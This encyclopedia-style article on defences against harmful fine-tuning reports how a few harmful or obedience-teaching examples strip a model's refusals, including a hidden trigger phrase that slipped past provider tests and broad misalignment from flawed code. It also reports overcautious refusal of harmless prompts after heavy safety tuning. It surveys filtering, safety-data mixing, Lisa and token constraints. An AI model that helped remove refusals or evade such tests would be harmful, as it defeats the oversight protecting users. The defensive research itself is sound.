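# Defences against harmful fine-tuning of language models

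## What fine-tuning does to safety training, and who can prevent it

Harmful fine-tuning is further training that weakens a language model's refusals, whether or not the person doing it intends that. Developers train chat models to refuse requests such as those for malware or help with fraud. When companies and hobbyists retrain such a model on their own data to improve it at a particular task, it often stops refusing these requests. Defences against harmful fine-tuning preserve the refusals while people adapt the model, or at least make them harder to remove. Most of the research dates from October 2023 or later, when several groups independently found, almost in the same week, how easily fine-tuning can undo a model's safety training.

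### Safety training, fine-tuning and LoRA

A language model is first trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. This gives the model a great deal of knowledge, some of it dangerous, but no tendency to refuse requests, so developers add one afterwards. The simplest method is to write refusals to many harmful requests and train the model to reproduce them. Large developers also use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers and the training makes the kind they prefer more probable. The resulting safety-trained model refuses harmful requests and answers ordinary ones, but it retains much of the dangerous knowledge.

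Supervised fine-tuning puts the same machinery to the user's purposes. The user supplies examples, each consisting of a system prompt $s$ (standing instructions to the model), a message $u$, and the answer $a$ that the model ought to give. If $\theta$ stands for the model's current weights, training looks for a change $\Delta\theta$ that makes the $m$ desired answers as probable as possible:

$$\min_{\Delta\theta} \; \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p\,(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta)$$

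This sum is called the loss. It is near zero when the model is almost certain to give the desired answers, and it grows as those answers become less likely. At each step, the training software calculates which small change to the weights would lower the loss fastest and moves them in that direction. The learning rate sets the size of the step, and one pass through the data is an epoch. The loss doesn't include refusals, so if a change that helps on the user's examples also makes refusals less likely, nothing in the training prevents it.

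Full fine-tuning changes every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves each original weight matrix $W$ fixed and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product it adds to give $W + BA$. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and a rank of 8, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. This reduction makes it attractive to anyone who hosts fine-tuning for many customers. LoRA can still undo safety training. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) record in their survey, *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, that one of the 2023 experiments removed refusals with LoRA alone.

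### Harmful data, harmless data and mixtures

In the crudest case, someone fine-tunes a model deliberately to undo its safety training. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned two safety-trained models on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, and Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model whose parameters Meta publishes, so anyone can retrain it without oversight. They then gave each model 330 new harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit, and had GPT-4 grade every answer from 1 to 5. Their harmfulness rate is the share of answers with the worst grade.

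| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before → after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 examples of an obedient persona (worst run) | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

(The starting figures differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt.)

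Training on ten examples cost less than $0.20 at OpenAI and took five gradient steps on Llama. The persona data is in some ways more worrying than the openly harmful data, because its ten examples contained nothing toxic and only taught the model to put obedience first.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Shadow Alignment*, found much the same in eight open-weight models from five organisations, using 100 harmful examples and about an hour on one graphics processor. They tested refusals on illegal activity, hate speech and malware, which they had excluded from the training data, so the models had not simply memorised the topics. Training in English also weakened refusals in French and Chinese. The altered models still answered ordinary questions well, so they remained useful to a malicious user and showed no obvious sign of damage.

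Alpaca and Dolly, in the last two rows of the table, are public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers, and neither was designed as an attack. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned models on them for a single epoch, using Meta's recommended settings for Llama, and the models still became less likely to refuse harmful requests. They suggest that the new training may overwrite the model's safety training, or that training only on helpful answers may upset the balance the developer had set between helping and refusing. Their experiments do not show which explanation is correct. A higher learning rate and smaller batches generally made the damage worse. Malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning were consistently among the categories where safety was weaker.

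Between these extremes, some users have data that is mostly fine but accidentally includes harmful examples. A firm that trains on its own chat logs, for example, may never have read them all. Huang and colleagues think such accidents are more common than sabotage. They describe the whole range by the harmful ratio $p$, the share of harmful examples in the fine-tuning data. Purely benign fine-tuning has $p = 0$.

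### A model that still passes its task test

Huang and colleagues study one such mixture in detail. They start from Llama2-7B, the version Meta released without safety training, and safety-train it themselves using LoRA and 1,000 examples from BeaverTails, a public dataset that pairs harmful questions with both safe and harmful answers. Because they chose the safety data, they can later measure how much of it the model has forgotten.

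Then they simulate the user by fine-tuning the model for 20 epochs on another 1,000 examples. Most come from SST2, a standard task in which the model labels a sentence from a film review as positive or negative. The rest are harmful question-and-answer pairs, so $p = 0.1$ means 100 harmful pairs and 900 review sentences. Finally, they run a classifier built for BeaverTails on the model's answers to harmful test questions. The harmful score is the percentage of answers the classifier flags as harmful.

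As the harmful ratio rises, the harmful score climbs substantially but accuracy on SST2 barely changes, so someone who fine-tunes a model to sort film reviews and tests it only on that task will see nothing wrong. Huang and colleagues ran the same fine-tuning on a copy of Llama2-7B that had never had safety training. The comparison shows that safety training gave a little protection until the harmful ratio was high enough to overcome it.

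Fine-tuning on SST2 alone left the harmful score almost unchanged, which appears to conflict with the Alpaca and Dolly results. The kind of data probably matters, because SST2 teaches the model to output a label, while Alpaca and Dolly contain many compliant answers to open-ended instructions. The training settings also differed. Huang and colleagues chose a low learning rate, $10^{-5}$, partly because it did not raise the harmful score much, while Qi and colleagues trained all of Llama's weights at twice that rate. Claims that benign data is safe or dangerous are of little use unless they specify the data and the learning rate.

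### What changes inside the model

Huang and colleagues follow three other quantities to find out why the harmful score rises.

One measure is the loss on the safety data, which is higher when the fine-tuned model assigns lower probability to the safe answers used in safety training. In the safety-trained model, this loss rises with the proportion of harmful examples in the fine-tuning data, so the model is forgetting those answers. In the copy without safety training, the loss starts high and stays high because that model never learned them.

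Another measure is the loss on harmful data, meaning how improbable harmful answers are under the model. The model was fine-tuned on either purely harmful examples or pure SST2, and the loss was measured during training. Harmful fine-tuning lowered the loss on the training examples, as expected, and also on unseen harmful examples. This fits the result for GPT-3.5 Turbo, where fine-tuning on ten examples made the model answer nearly the whole range of 330 harmful requests. Fine-tuning on SST2 slightly raised the loss on the harmful training examples.

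The last is representation drift. As a model processes text, each layer produces vectors of activations, the model's features. Huang and colleagues feed the same safety examples to the model before and after fine-tuning, take the output $h$ of each attention layer, and measure the Euclidean distance between the two versions:

$$\text{drift}(x) = \lVert h(x;\ \theta + \Delta\theta) - h(x;\ \theta) \rVert_2$$

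Feature drift and the harmful score both increase with the harmful ratio, so drift is a plausible but unproven cause of the lost refusals. Features also drift, though less, in the copy that was never trained to refuse, and Huang and colleagues leave open whether every harmful fine-tuning attack produces drift.

These measurements suggest that defenders can either preserve the safety training, for instance by limiting drift, or reduce the model's harmful knowledge so that fine-tuning has less to restore. If the safety training were perfectly preserved, the model would learn whatever harmful examples it was trained on and still refuse every other harmful request. Huang and colleagues know of no successful attempt at this. Several groups have instead tried to make harmful data untrainable, so that the loss on it stays high however long the attacker trains.

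### Who controls the training

How much a defender can do depends mostly on who runs the fine-tuning. In a fine-tuning service, users upload data, and the provider runs the training, keeps the weights, and gives users access to the finished model over the internet. In the usual threat model, the attacker controls only the data, while the provider can remove examples, change the training method, and test or repair the model before anyone uses it. The provider is also blamed for harmful answers, because they come from its servers. Huang and colleagues consider a user who corrupts a model on purpose to get the provider into legal trouble.

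An attacker with open weights can do everything a provider can, including choosing the learning rate and optimiser, training for as long as they can afford, and starting again from the original file if a run fails. The developer can intervene only before publishing the weights. The same applies to a closed model once its weights leak. Policy researchers at Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) argue that fine-tuning services bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones. That is true of what an attacker can achieve, but the defender's options are still very different.

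| Stage | What the defender does | Fine-tuning service | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Keeps harmful text out of the original corpus | Yes | Yes |
| Safety training | Makes refusals harder to remove later | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | Screens data, mixes in safety examples, or limits how far the model moves | Yes | Only if the person training cooperates |
| After fine-tuning | Tests the model and repairs it | Yes | Only if the person training cooperates |

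Defences that rely on the fine-tuner's cooperation are still useful, because most people who fine-tune an open-weight model don't want to make it dangerous. Qi and colleagues suggest that open-source training tools could mix in safety data by default. Against someone who wants to remove the model's refusals, only the defences in the first two rows of the table are relevant.

Providers could repeat the whole safety training after each customer's fine-tuning job, but Huang and colleagues give two reasons why they usually do not. Safety datasets are large, and providers would pay for this training again with every request. The extra training can also make the model worse at the task the customer paid for.

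### What counts as success

A defence has to make the model resistant, meaning that it stays harmless after fine-tuning, while keeping it useful. Resistance alone is trivial to achieve, since a model that refuses everything has it. Resistance also comes in degrees. A defender might show that no attack tried so far makes the model harmful, or only that an attack needs at least a certain number of training steps. With open weights, even the weaker result is valuable if those steps cost more than attackers can spend, but the defender should then state that cost.

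Researchers measure resistance by the harmful score, as in the SST2 example, or by the attack success rate, which is the percentage of harmful test requests that the model complies with, according to a stated judge. Some groups use a moderation classifier as the judge, some have GPT-4 grade the answers, and others search the text for stock refusal phrases. Yang and colleagues noticed that some models called a request illegal and then answered it, and a search for refusal phrases could easily count such an answer as safe. They checked by hand the answers that remained after applying their automatic rules. Qi and colleagues counted only answers that received the worst of five grades. Percentages from different papers are comparable only if the judge and the test questions are the same.

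Assessing a defended model's usefulness requires two measurements. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary tasks before any attack or further training, and it shows how much the defence itself has reduced performance. Fine-tuning accuracy is the model's accuracy on the user's own task after fine-tuning, which for SST2 means the share of film reviews it labels correctly. A defence can leave clean accuracy unchanged and still make the model hard for customers to fine-tune.

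In a fair test, the simulated attack must also use harmful examples that are not in the defender's stock. Defenders usually hold a stock of safety examples, and often harmful ones too. If the attack reuses those harmful examples, the experiment only shows that the defence works against an attack the defender has already seen.

Harmful scores may also miss emergent misalignment, which is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. Huang and colleagues describe a case from March 2025 in which a model fine-tuned on computer code with security flaws gave harmful answers to open-ended questions unrelated to programming. They classify this as an attack with benign data because the code passes a moderation filter, although code with deliberate flaws is benign only in that sense. The training data contains no harmful requests of the usual sort, and the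 harm can appear in reply to an innocent question, so a test that consists entirely of harmful requests may miss it.

### Hosted fine-tuning in late 2026

OpenAI is shutting down the fine-tuning service that was used in the 2023 experiments. According to its published timeline, it closed fine-tuning on May 7, 2026 to organisations that had never used it, and on July 2 to those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until January 6, 2027. Their existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires the base model, which for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 will happen on January 14.

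While its fine-tuning service lasts, OpenAI tests each finished model in 13 categories, including hate, self-harm, violence and advice on illicit acts. According to its *Supervised fine-tuning* guide, the company blocks deployment of a model that fails too many test cases in any one category. OpenAI accepts datasets as small as ten examples, the same number that broke GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training. Testing the finished model can catch damage from data that looked innocent, but it can miss damage that an attacker has hidden. One GPT-3.5 Turbo model that Qi and colleagues fine-tuned gave answers with the most harmful grade to 4.2% of harmful requests, but to 63.3% of the same requests when a secret phrase followed them.

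Microsoft was still expanding its fine-tuning service in April 2026, when it extended reinforcement fine-tuning of OpenAI's o4-mini to more than 13 of its cloud regions (Microsoft, 2026). This method rewards good answers instead of supplying them. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, which covers GPT-4o and GPT-4, describes one check on the uploaded data before training and another on the finished model, in which an automated system holds simulated conversations with it. Failing the data check stops the job, and failing the model check stops deployment. Both checks cover violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm, but the list omits malware and fraud, which are among the categories where Qi and colleagues saw benign fine-tuning do the most consistent damage.

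Google Cloud offers supervised, preference-based and reinforcement tuning of its Gemini models. Its overview of these options describes no safety check, but Huang and colleagues report that Google, like OpenAI, screens what users upload. Google and Microsoft also host fine-tuning of open models. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* gives Llama 3.1 as an example. The provider's checks on open models protect mainly against accidents, because anyone whose data fails the checks can download the same weights and train them elsewhere.

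## Screening the user's data and mixing in safety examples

### Filtering with a moderation model

A provider can delete harmful examples from a customer's data before training on it. The usual tool is a moderation model, a classifier that labels each example harmful or harmless. In their survey, Huang and colleagues tested the BeaverTails moderation model and found that it missed 7.71% of harmful examples and wrongly flagged 3.64% of harmless ones.

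Suppose a customer uploads 10,000 examples, 10% of them harmful. The filter misses about 77 of the 1,000 harmful examples and deletes about 328 of the 9,000 harmless ones. That leaves roughly 8,750 examples for training, of which 0.9% are harmful. If only 1% of the uploaded examples are harmful, about 8 harmful examples get through, but the filter deletes 360 harmless examples along with 92 harmful ones, so about four out of five deletions are mistakes.

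Miss rates also vary widely with the data. *Legilimens* (2024), a paper on content moderation, reports miss rates from 8% to 71% for the same model across datasets. At 71%, about 710 of the 1,000 harmful examples would remain.

In *Lisa*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested how much filtering helps by fine-tuning a safety-trained Llama2-7B on 5,000 examples, with and without the BeaverTails filter. The model's harmful score, the percentage of test questions it answered harmfully, was already about 34 before fine-tuning, so a score near 34 afterwards means that fine-tuning did no further damage. When 10% of the data was harmful, filtering lowered the score from 46.2 to 35.0. When 80% was harmful, filtering lowered it only from 45.4 to 43.2, because about a quarter of the remaining data was still harmful. These figures may make filtering look more effective than it is, since the same moderation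 model filtered the data and judged the answers, and any harm it can't recognise would be missed both times.

Even a perfect filter for harmful text would not prevent the damage that harmless data can do. In *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) studied LLaVA-v1.5-7B, a model made by training the language model Vicuna to answer questions about images. That training raised the attack success rate on one set of unsafe prompts from 9.5% to 26.5%. Llama Guard, Meta's moderation model, flagged 247 of the training examples. Zong and colleagues deleted them and retrained the model, but this only lowered the rate to 22.5%.

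### Scoring examples by their effect on refusals

A more direct approach is to estimate how each example affects the model's refusals, whatever its text looks like. Huang and colleagues describe two such methods. SEAL (2024) solves an inner problem of fine-tuning on a selection of the user's examples and an outer problem of choosing that selection so that the resulting model still does well on safety data. The Bayesian Data Scheduler (2025) estimates how likely each example is to be safe and gives doubtful examples less weight in the training loss.

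Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GradShield*, published a simpler method in May 2026. Ideally they would fine-tune the model with and without each example and compare the two models' safety, but that would take thousands of training runs. They approximate the difference with gradients, the directions in which a quantity rises fastest as the weights change:

$$\text{score}(x) = g\big(\nabla_\theta L(\theta_0, x)\big) \cdot \nabla_\theta S(\theta_0)$$

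Here $\theta_0$ is the model before fine-tuning, $L$ is the loss on the user's example $x$, and $g$ is whatever the optimiser does to a gradient before applying it. $S$ measures the model's tendency to refuse one harmful test request, calculated as the raw score the model gives to "I" as the first word of its answer (as in "I cannot help") minus the score for "Sure". Training moves the weights against the loss gradient, so a positive result means a step on this example makes refusal less likely. The approximation holds only when the learning rate is small. The choice of test request matters little, as scores from a single request had a correlation of 0.92 with the average from nine others.

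GradShield starts by fine-tuning on all the data and testing the result. If the model passes, the provider releases it, having used almost no extra computation. If it fails, the provider scores every example, deletes those above a threshold and fine-tunes the original model again on the rest. When the scores form two clear groups, the threshold falls between them. Otherwise, it is two standard deviations above the mean. The provider lowers the threshold if the new model is still unsafe, raises it if the model has become bad at the user's task, and rejects the job after a set number of failed attempts.

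Hu and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 1,000 dialogue-summary examples and 100 harmful examples. They counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no stock refusal phrase. This is a crude measure, but GPT-4.1's grades showed much the same pattern.

| Attack success rate (%) | Explicit harmful answers | Red-team conversations | Obedient persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 98 | 16 | 75 |
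| OpenAI's moderation filter | 75 | 21 | 29 |
| Llama Guard filter | 7 | 11 | 53 |
| Safety examples mixed in | 93 | 0 | 8 |
| SEAL | 98 | 15 | not reported |
| GradShield | 1 | 6 | 1 |

(The persona figures are averages of five runs, and the two filters varied widely between runs.)

Llama Guard did well against openly harmful data and badly against the non-toxic persona examples. Mixing in 100 safety examples did the reverse. GradShield was the only method that worked on all three. SEAL had almost no effect, although the developers of a competing method ran this test.

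GradShield more than doubles the time a contaminated fine-tuning job takes. Scoring takes about as long as one epoch of training, so Hu and colleagues put the overhead at 25% for a four-epoch job, but that figure leaves out the second fine-tuning run. A contaminated job needs four epochs, then scoring, then nearly four more epochs. The method also weakens when most of the data is harmful. With a harmful ratio of 90%, the attack success rate was still 25% after two rounds of filtering.

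GradShield relies on the safety test to detect problems and on a starting model that still refuses harmful requests. Attackers can disguise harmful examples, for instance by encoding them, so that neither a moderation model nor an ordinary safety test detects a problem. Hu and colleagues exclude such attacks from their threat model.

### Harmful text inside useful examples

All of these filters keep or delete whole examples. In *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples*, An, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied training data with harmful material inside otherwise useful examples. Two moderation models blocked far fewer of these examples than of plainly harmful ones.

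Their defence, Dual-Reference SFT, appeared in June 2026 and adjusts training token by token. It needs two fixed reference models. One is the safety-trained model, and the other is a copy that the provider has deliberately broken by fine-tuning it on harmful data. On harmless text the two give similar probabilities to the next token, but on harmful text the broken copy finds the token much more probable. If $p^{+}$ is the probability from the safe model and $p^{-}$ the probability from the broken one, then at the settings An and colleagues use, the method multiplies the ordinary training update for each token by approximately

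$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{2p^{+}}{p^{+}+p^{-}}\right)$$

A token with probability 0.30 under the safe model and 0.25 under the broken one gets its full update. If the probabilities are 0.001 and 0.2, the token gets about 1% of its update.

The results depend heavily on the task and the model. When the harmful material was mixed in with school maths problems, the defence cut Llama-2-7B-Chat's attack success rate from 42.2% to 1.3%, while maths accuracy fell from 40.6% to 38.1%. With dialogue summaries, it cut the rate only from 77.2% to 48.7%. Gemma-3-4B-IT, a smaller Google model, still complied with 75.4% of harmful requests after training on the summaries with the defence in place.

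An and colleagues also point out that the broken copy has to cover the kinds of harm an attacker might use. If the copy behaves like the safe model on some topic, there is no difference between them to detect.

### Adding refusals to the training data

Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't train the model to refuse, so the simplest remedy is to add refusals to the data. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) did this in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, before most of the research on harmful fine-tuning, and later papers call their method SafeInstr. They took 2,000 hostile questions that Anthropic had collected, had GPT-3.5 Turbo write safe answers, and reviewed the answers by hand. They also had GPT-3.5 Turbo turn the questions into instructions, so that "How do I break into a house?" became a request for a step-by-step guide.

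They then added between 100 and 2,000 of these examples to 20,000 everyday instructions from Alpaca and fine-tuned three models with LoRA. Harmfulness began to fall with only 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 reduced it substantially. The models' ordinary abilities hardly changed. On BoolQ, a yes-or-no reading test, LLaMA 7B scored 77.2% without safety examples and 77.1% with 2,000 of them.

With 2,000 safety examples, however, the model responded with exaggerated caution to more than half of 50 harmless prompts that only sound dangerous, such as questions about killing weeds. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the training data had too few prompts like these.

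The format of the safety examples also mattered. Models trained to refuse harmful questions complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained to refuse harmful instructions.

This experiment started from base models with no safety training. It shows that a few hundred examples can teach a model to refuse, but it doesn't directly show that they preserve refusals a model already has.

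Zong and colleagues applied the idea to a model that was becoming less likely to refuse harmful requests. Their dataset, VLGuard, has 2,000 images and about 3,000 pairs of instructions and answers. Each of the 1,023 safe images comes with one harmless instruction and one harmful one, so the model can't rely on the image alone to decide whether to refuse. A developer can mix VLGuard into the main training or use it afterwards to restore safety, together with some ordinary examples to prevent excessive refusal. Zong and colleagues report large gains in safety with little or no loss of helpfulness.

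A later comparison, *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models* (2025), was less favourable. It combined VLGuard with 5,000 ordinary examples from the training data of LLaVA-v1.5. LLaVA stayed as helpful as before, but InternVL2-8B became overcautious and noticeably less helpful. The researchers attribute LLaVA's result to the match between the ordinary examples and its original training data. The harmless examples in a mixture therefore need to be chosen as carefully as the refusals.

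### A procedure for mixing

These results suggest the following procedure for a provider that wants to mix safety examples into a customer's job:

1. Choose harmful requests from every category the provider prohibits, each with a good refusal. Add harmless requests that use the same vocabulary, with helpful answers. Keep all of them separate from the test questions. (Providers can also select examples by perplexity, a measure of how predictable the model finds a text, which a later section covers.)
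2. Set the number of safety examples at 3% to 5% of the number of user examples, then adjust it after testing. For a small job this may be too few to cover the prohibited categories, and the share will have to be larger.
3. Put the safety examples into the user's format, with the same system prompt and layout. Huang and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which safety data that imitated the user's task and prompting style gave better protection.
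4. Spread the safety examples through the whole run, so that the model doesn't see them all at the start and then forget them. These are ordinary examples, unlike the deliberately perturbed batches that some adversarial training alternates with clean ones.
5. Test the finished model on new harmful requests, on harmless requests that sound dangerous, and on the user's task. If it refuses too many harmless requests, add more of them to the mixture or reduce the number of refusals.

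For a customer with 1,000 examples, adding 5% means adding 50 safety examples. With batches of 10, an epoch then takes 105 steps instead of 100, so training costs 5% more if the safety examples are about as long as the customer's. But if the customer's examples are film reviews of 40 tokens each and the safety examples have 200 tokens each, the safety examples add 10,000 tokens to the customer's 40,000, and the extra cost is closer to 25%.

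Mixing in 50 safety examples may help against accidental damage, but it is a weak defence against sabotage. In the GradShield tests, the attack success rate was still 93% with 100 safety examples when the data also contained 100 explicitly harmful answers.

### Lisa: alternating between safety data and user data

Huang and colleagues thought that simply mixing safety examples into the user's data would scale badly, because the provider must add more safety examples as the user supplies more data to keep the same balance. They proposed Lisa (lazy safety alignment), which alternates between training on the user's data and on safety examples.

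Write $f(w)$ for the loss on the safety data and $h(w)$ for the loss on the user's data, where $w$ stands for the weights. Each cycle of Lisa has two phases. Starting from the current weights $w_t$, the provider first takes 100 steps on safety data to reduce

$$f(w) + \frac{\rho}{2}\lVert w - w_t \rVert^2$$

and arrives at new weights $\tilde{w}_{t+1}$. It then takes 900 steps on the user's data to reduce

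$$h(w) + \frac{\rho}{2}\lVert w - \tilde{w}_{t+1} \rVert^2$$

The cycle repeats until training ends. The second part of each expression, the proximal term, grows with the squared distance from the point where the phase began, so neither phase can move far from the result of the other. $\rho$ sets the term's strength, and Huang and colleagues use 1 by default.

Huang and colleagues added the proximal term because alternation alone did little when most steps went to the user's data. Without the term, the harmful score was 51.6 with no safety steps, 48.4 with 100 safety steps and 900 on the user's data, and 46.0 with 500 of each. The weights moved far between the end of one phase and the end of the other, and the researchers suspect that each phase was reversing the other's effects.

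Their main comparison used Llama2-7B and 5,000 examples, 10% of them harmful and the rest SST2 film reviews. This comparison included a separate run of alternation alone, which gave a slightly higher score than the one above.

| Method | Harmful score | Fine-tuning accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 51.6 | 95.0% |
| Plain mixing with 1,000 safety examples | 43.9 | 95.2% |
| Alternation alone | 49.0 | 95.2% |
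| Proximal term alone | 32.3 | 87.3% |
| Lisa | 40.2 | 94.8% |

Since the model started at about 34, plain mixing prevented a little under half of the damage and Lisa prevented nearly two thirds. Alternation alone did worse than plain mixing, so Lisa's advantage comes from the proximal term.

The objection about scaling is less convincing, because adding 5% more examples to every dataset increases computation by 5% whether the job is large or small. Lisa also uses a tenth of its steps to train on safety data, however long the job lasts. It took 8.3% more time per 1,000 steps and about 3 GB more memory than ordinary fine-tuning. The better argument for Lisa is that it gave more protection than mixing for roughly the same computation.

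That protection can reduce accuracy more on harder tasks. When the user's data was school maths problems, Lisa lowered Llama2-7B's harmful score from 52.3 to 36.8, but accuracy fell from 22.1% to 17.9%. Mistral-7B's accuracy instead rose from 24.3% to 28.0%. An and colleagues later found a larger drop in accuracy with Llama-2-7B-Chat, from 40.6% to 31.0%, when the maths data contained harmful material. When they fine-tuned the same model on purely harmful data, Lisa only reduced the attack success rate from 87.8% to 60.9%.

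Lisa works better when the data is screened first. With the BeaverTails filter, it kept the harmful score between 33.7 and 35.5 at every harmful ratio Huang and colleagues tried, from 10% to 100%, although here too the same moderation model both filtered the data and judged the outputs.

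## Penalising changes in the model's outputs and weights

Lisa's proximal term keeps the weights close to their values from earlier in training. A provider can instead penalise changes in the model's outputs, which lets the weights move freely as long as the predictions stay close to the original model's.

### The KL penalty

The usual measure of closeness is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, which compares two probability distributions over the next token. Write $p_0$ for the original model's distribution and $p_\theta$ for that of the model in training. At each position $t$ of the user's answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, the provider adds the divergence to the ordinary task loss:

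$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_t \Big[ -\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) + \lambda \sum_{v} p_0(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log \frac{p_0(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{p_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})} \Big]$$

The first term is the task loss, or cross-entropy. The inner sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model.

Suppose the vocabulary has only three words, "I", "Sure" and "The", and the prompt is a harmful request. The original model gives them probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. The user's example begins with "Sure", and after some training the probabilities are 0.30, 0.60 and 0.10. The divergence is

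$$0.90 \ln\tfrac{0.90}{0.30} + 0.05 \ln\tfrac{0.05}{0.60} + 0.05 \ln\tfrac{0.05}{0.10} = 0.989 - 0.124 - 0.035 = 0.83$$

Meanwhile, the task loss has fallen from $-\ln 0.05 = 3.00$ to $-\ln 0.60 = 0.51$. With $\lambda = 1$, the change still lowers the total loss from 3.00 to 1.34. With $\lambda = 3$, the total is 3.00 again, so the change gives no net reduction.

The model does gain by moving less far from its original distribution. For a single token, the best compromise is a weighted average of the original distribution and the user's answer, $(\lambda p_0 + e)/(\lambda + 1)$, where $e$ puts all its probability on "Sure". That gives "Sure" a probability of 0.53 when $\lambda = 1$, 0.29 when $\lambda = 3$ and 0.14 when $\lambda = 10$. Real models share weights between tokens, so this formula doesn't hold exactly, but the penalty still limits the change without preventing it.

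The provider needs the original model's predictions on every training example, which would normally mean keeping a second model in memory. LoRA avoids this because it never alters the original weights. The training software runs each example once with the adapter on and once with it off, and the second run gives $p_0$. According to *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues, 2026), the remaining overhead is one more forward pass per step and memory for two tables, each with a score for every vocabulary token at every position. For a 500-token answer and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, each table has 64 million entries.

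The penalty's main weakness is that it measures drift on the user's own data. If that data is film reviews, the penalty keeps the model's predictions about film reviews close to the original model's, but only indirectly protects its answer to a request for malware.

### Holding the first few tokens

Much of a model's safety training affects only the first few words of its answers. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model, which had no safety training, answered 68.6% of the requests harmfully, but only 2.1% when the researchers started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot" and let it continue. When they started the safety-trained model's answers with five tokens of a harmful answer, it went on to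 give harmful content in 42.1% of cases.

This helps explain why a small amount of fine-tuning does so much damage. On harmful examples, the loss and its gradients were largest at the first few tokens, so fine-tuning changed the predictions for those tokens first and most. Two gradient steps raised the attack success rate on Llama from 1.5% to 22.4%, and six raised it to 87.9%.

Harmless data can have a similar effect. Llama tends to open a helpful answer with a phrase such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", whereas most task data goes straight to the answer. This mismatch also produces large early gradients, which Qi and colleagues suspect disrupt the model's refusals as well as these openings. When they trained the model on dialogue summaries, the attack success rate was 22.1% after ten steps and only 25.5% after more than 600.

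Their remedy was a loss that holds each token with its own strength $\beta_t$:

$$\min_\theta \; \sum_t -\frac{2}{\beta_t} \log \sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log \frac{p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{p_0(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The method multiplies the ordinary gradient for each token in the user's data by $2/(1 + r^{\beta_t})$, where $r$ is the token's current probability divided by its original probability. At the start $r = 1$, so the gradient is unchanged. Once a token is ten times as likely as it was originally, it gets 2% of its ordinary gradient if $\beta_t = 2$ and 89% if $\beta_t = 0.1$. Qi and colleagues set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest.

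They also raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps. The new loss starts with the same gradient as the old one, so training could otherwise break the model's refusals before the constraint takes effect. This warm-up mattered in their results for Llama-2-7B-Chat.

| Attack success rate (%) after training on | Ordinary | Ordinary, warm-up | Constrained | Constrained, warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
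| 100 harmful examples | 88.9 | 89.4 | 29.1 | 4.6 |
| Obedient persona | 79.5 | 44.8 | 69.6 | 8.1 |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4 | 3.8 | 23.1 | 3.2 |
| Database queries | 15.4 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 3.2 |

The model needed both the warm-up and the constraint to withstand harmful data. On the two harmless tasks, ten steps of warm-up alone gave nearly all the protection, which makes it one of the easiest precautions a provider can take. The constrained models learned their tasks nearly as well as the unconstrained ones, except on school maths, where their accuracy was 37.4% instead of 41.7%.

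Another response to the same finding is to make safety training deeper. Qi and colleagues trained Llama on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. This helped only partly, as later fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples still raised the attack success rate to 55.2%. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that staged safety training suppressed unsafe text about 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method between tokens 20 and 100 of an answer. That made models more resistant to attacks that use a harmful opening, which are different from fine-tuning attacks.

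The 2024 results have not held up well on newer models. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, retested the constrained loss on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with 4,500 maths problems and 500 harmful examples. The model complied with 80.0% of the requests in HarmBench, a standard set of harmful prompts, and its maths accuracy was 56.0%, slightly lower than before fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy to 81.7%. Wang and colleagues were testing a competitor's method, but an unlucky choice of settings alone is unlikely to explain such poor results on both measures.

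### PACT: a short list of safety tokens

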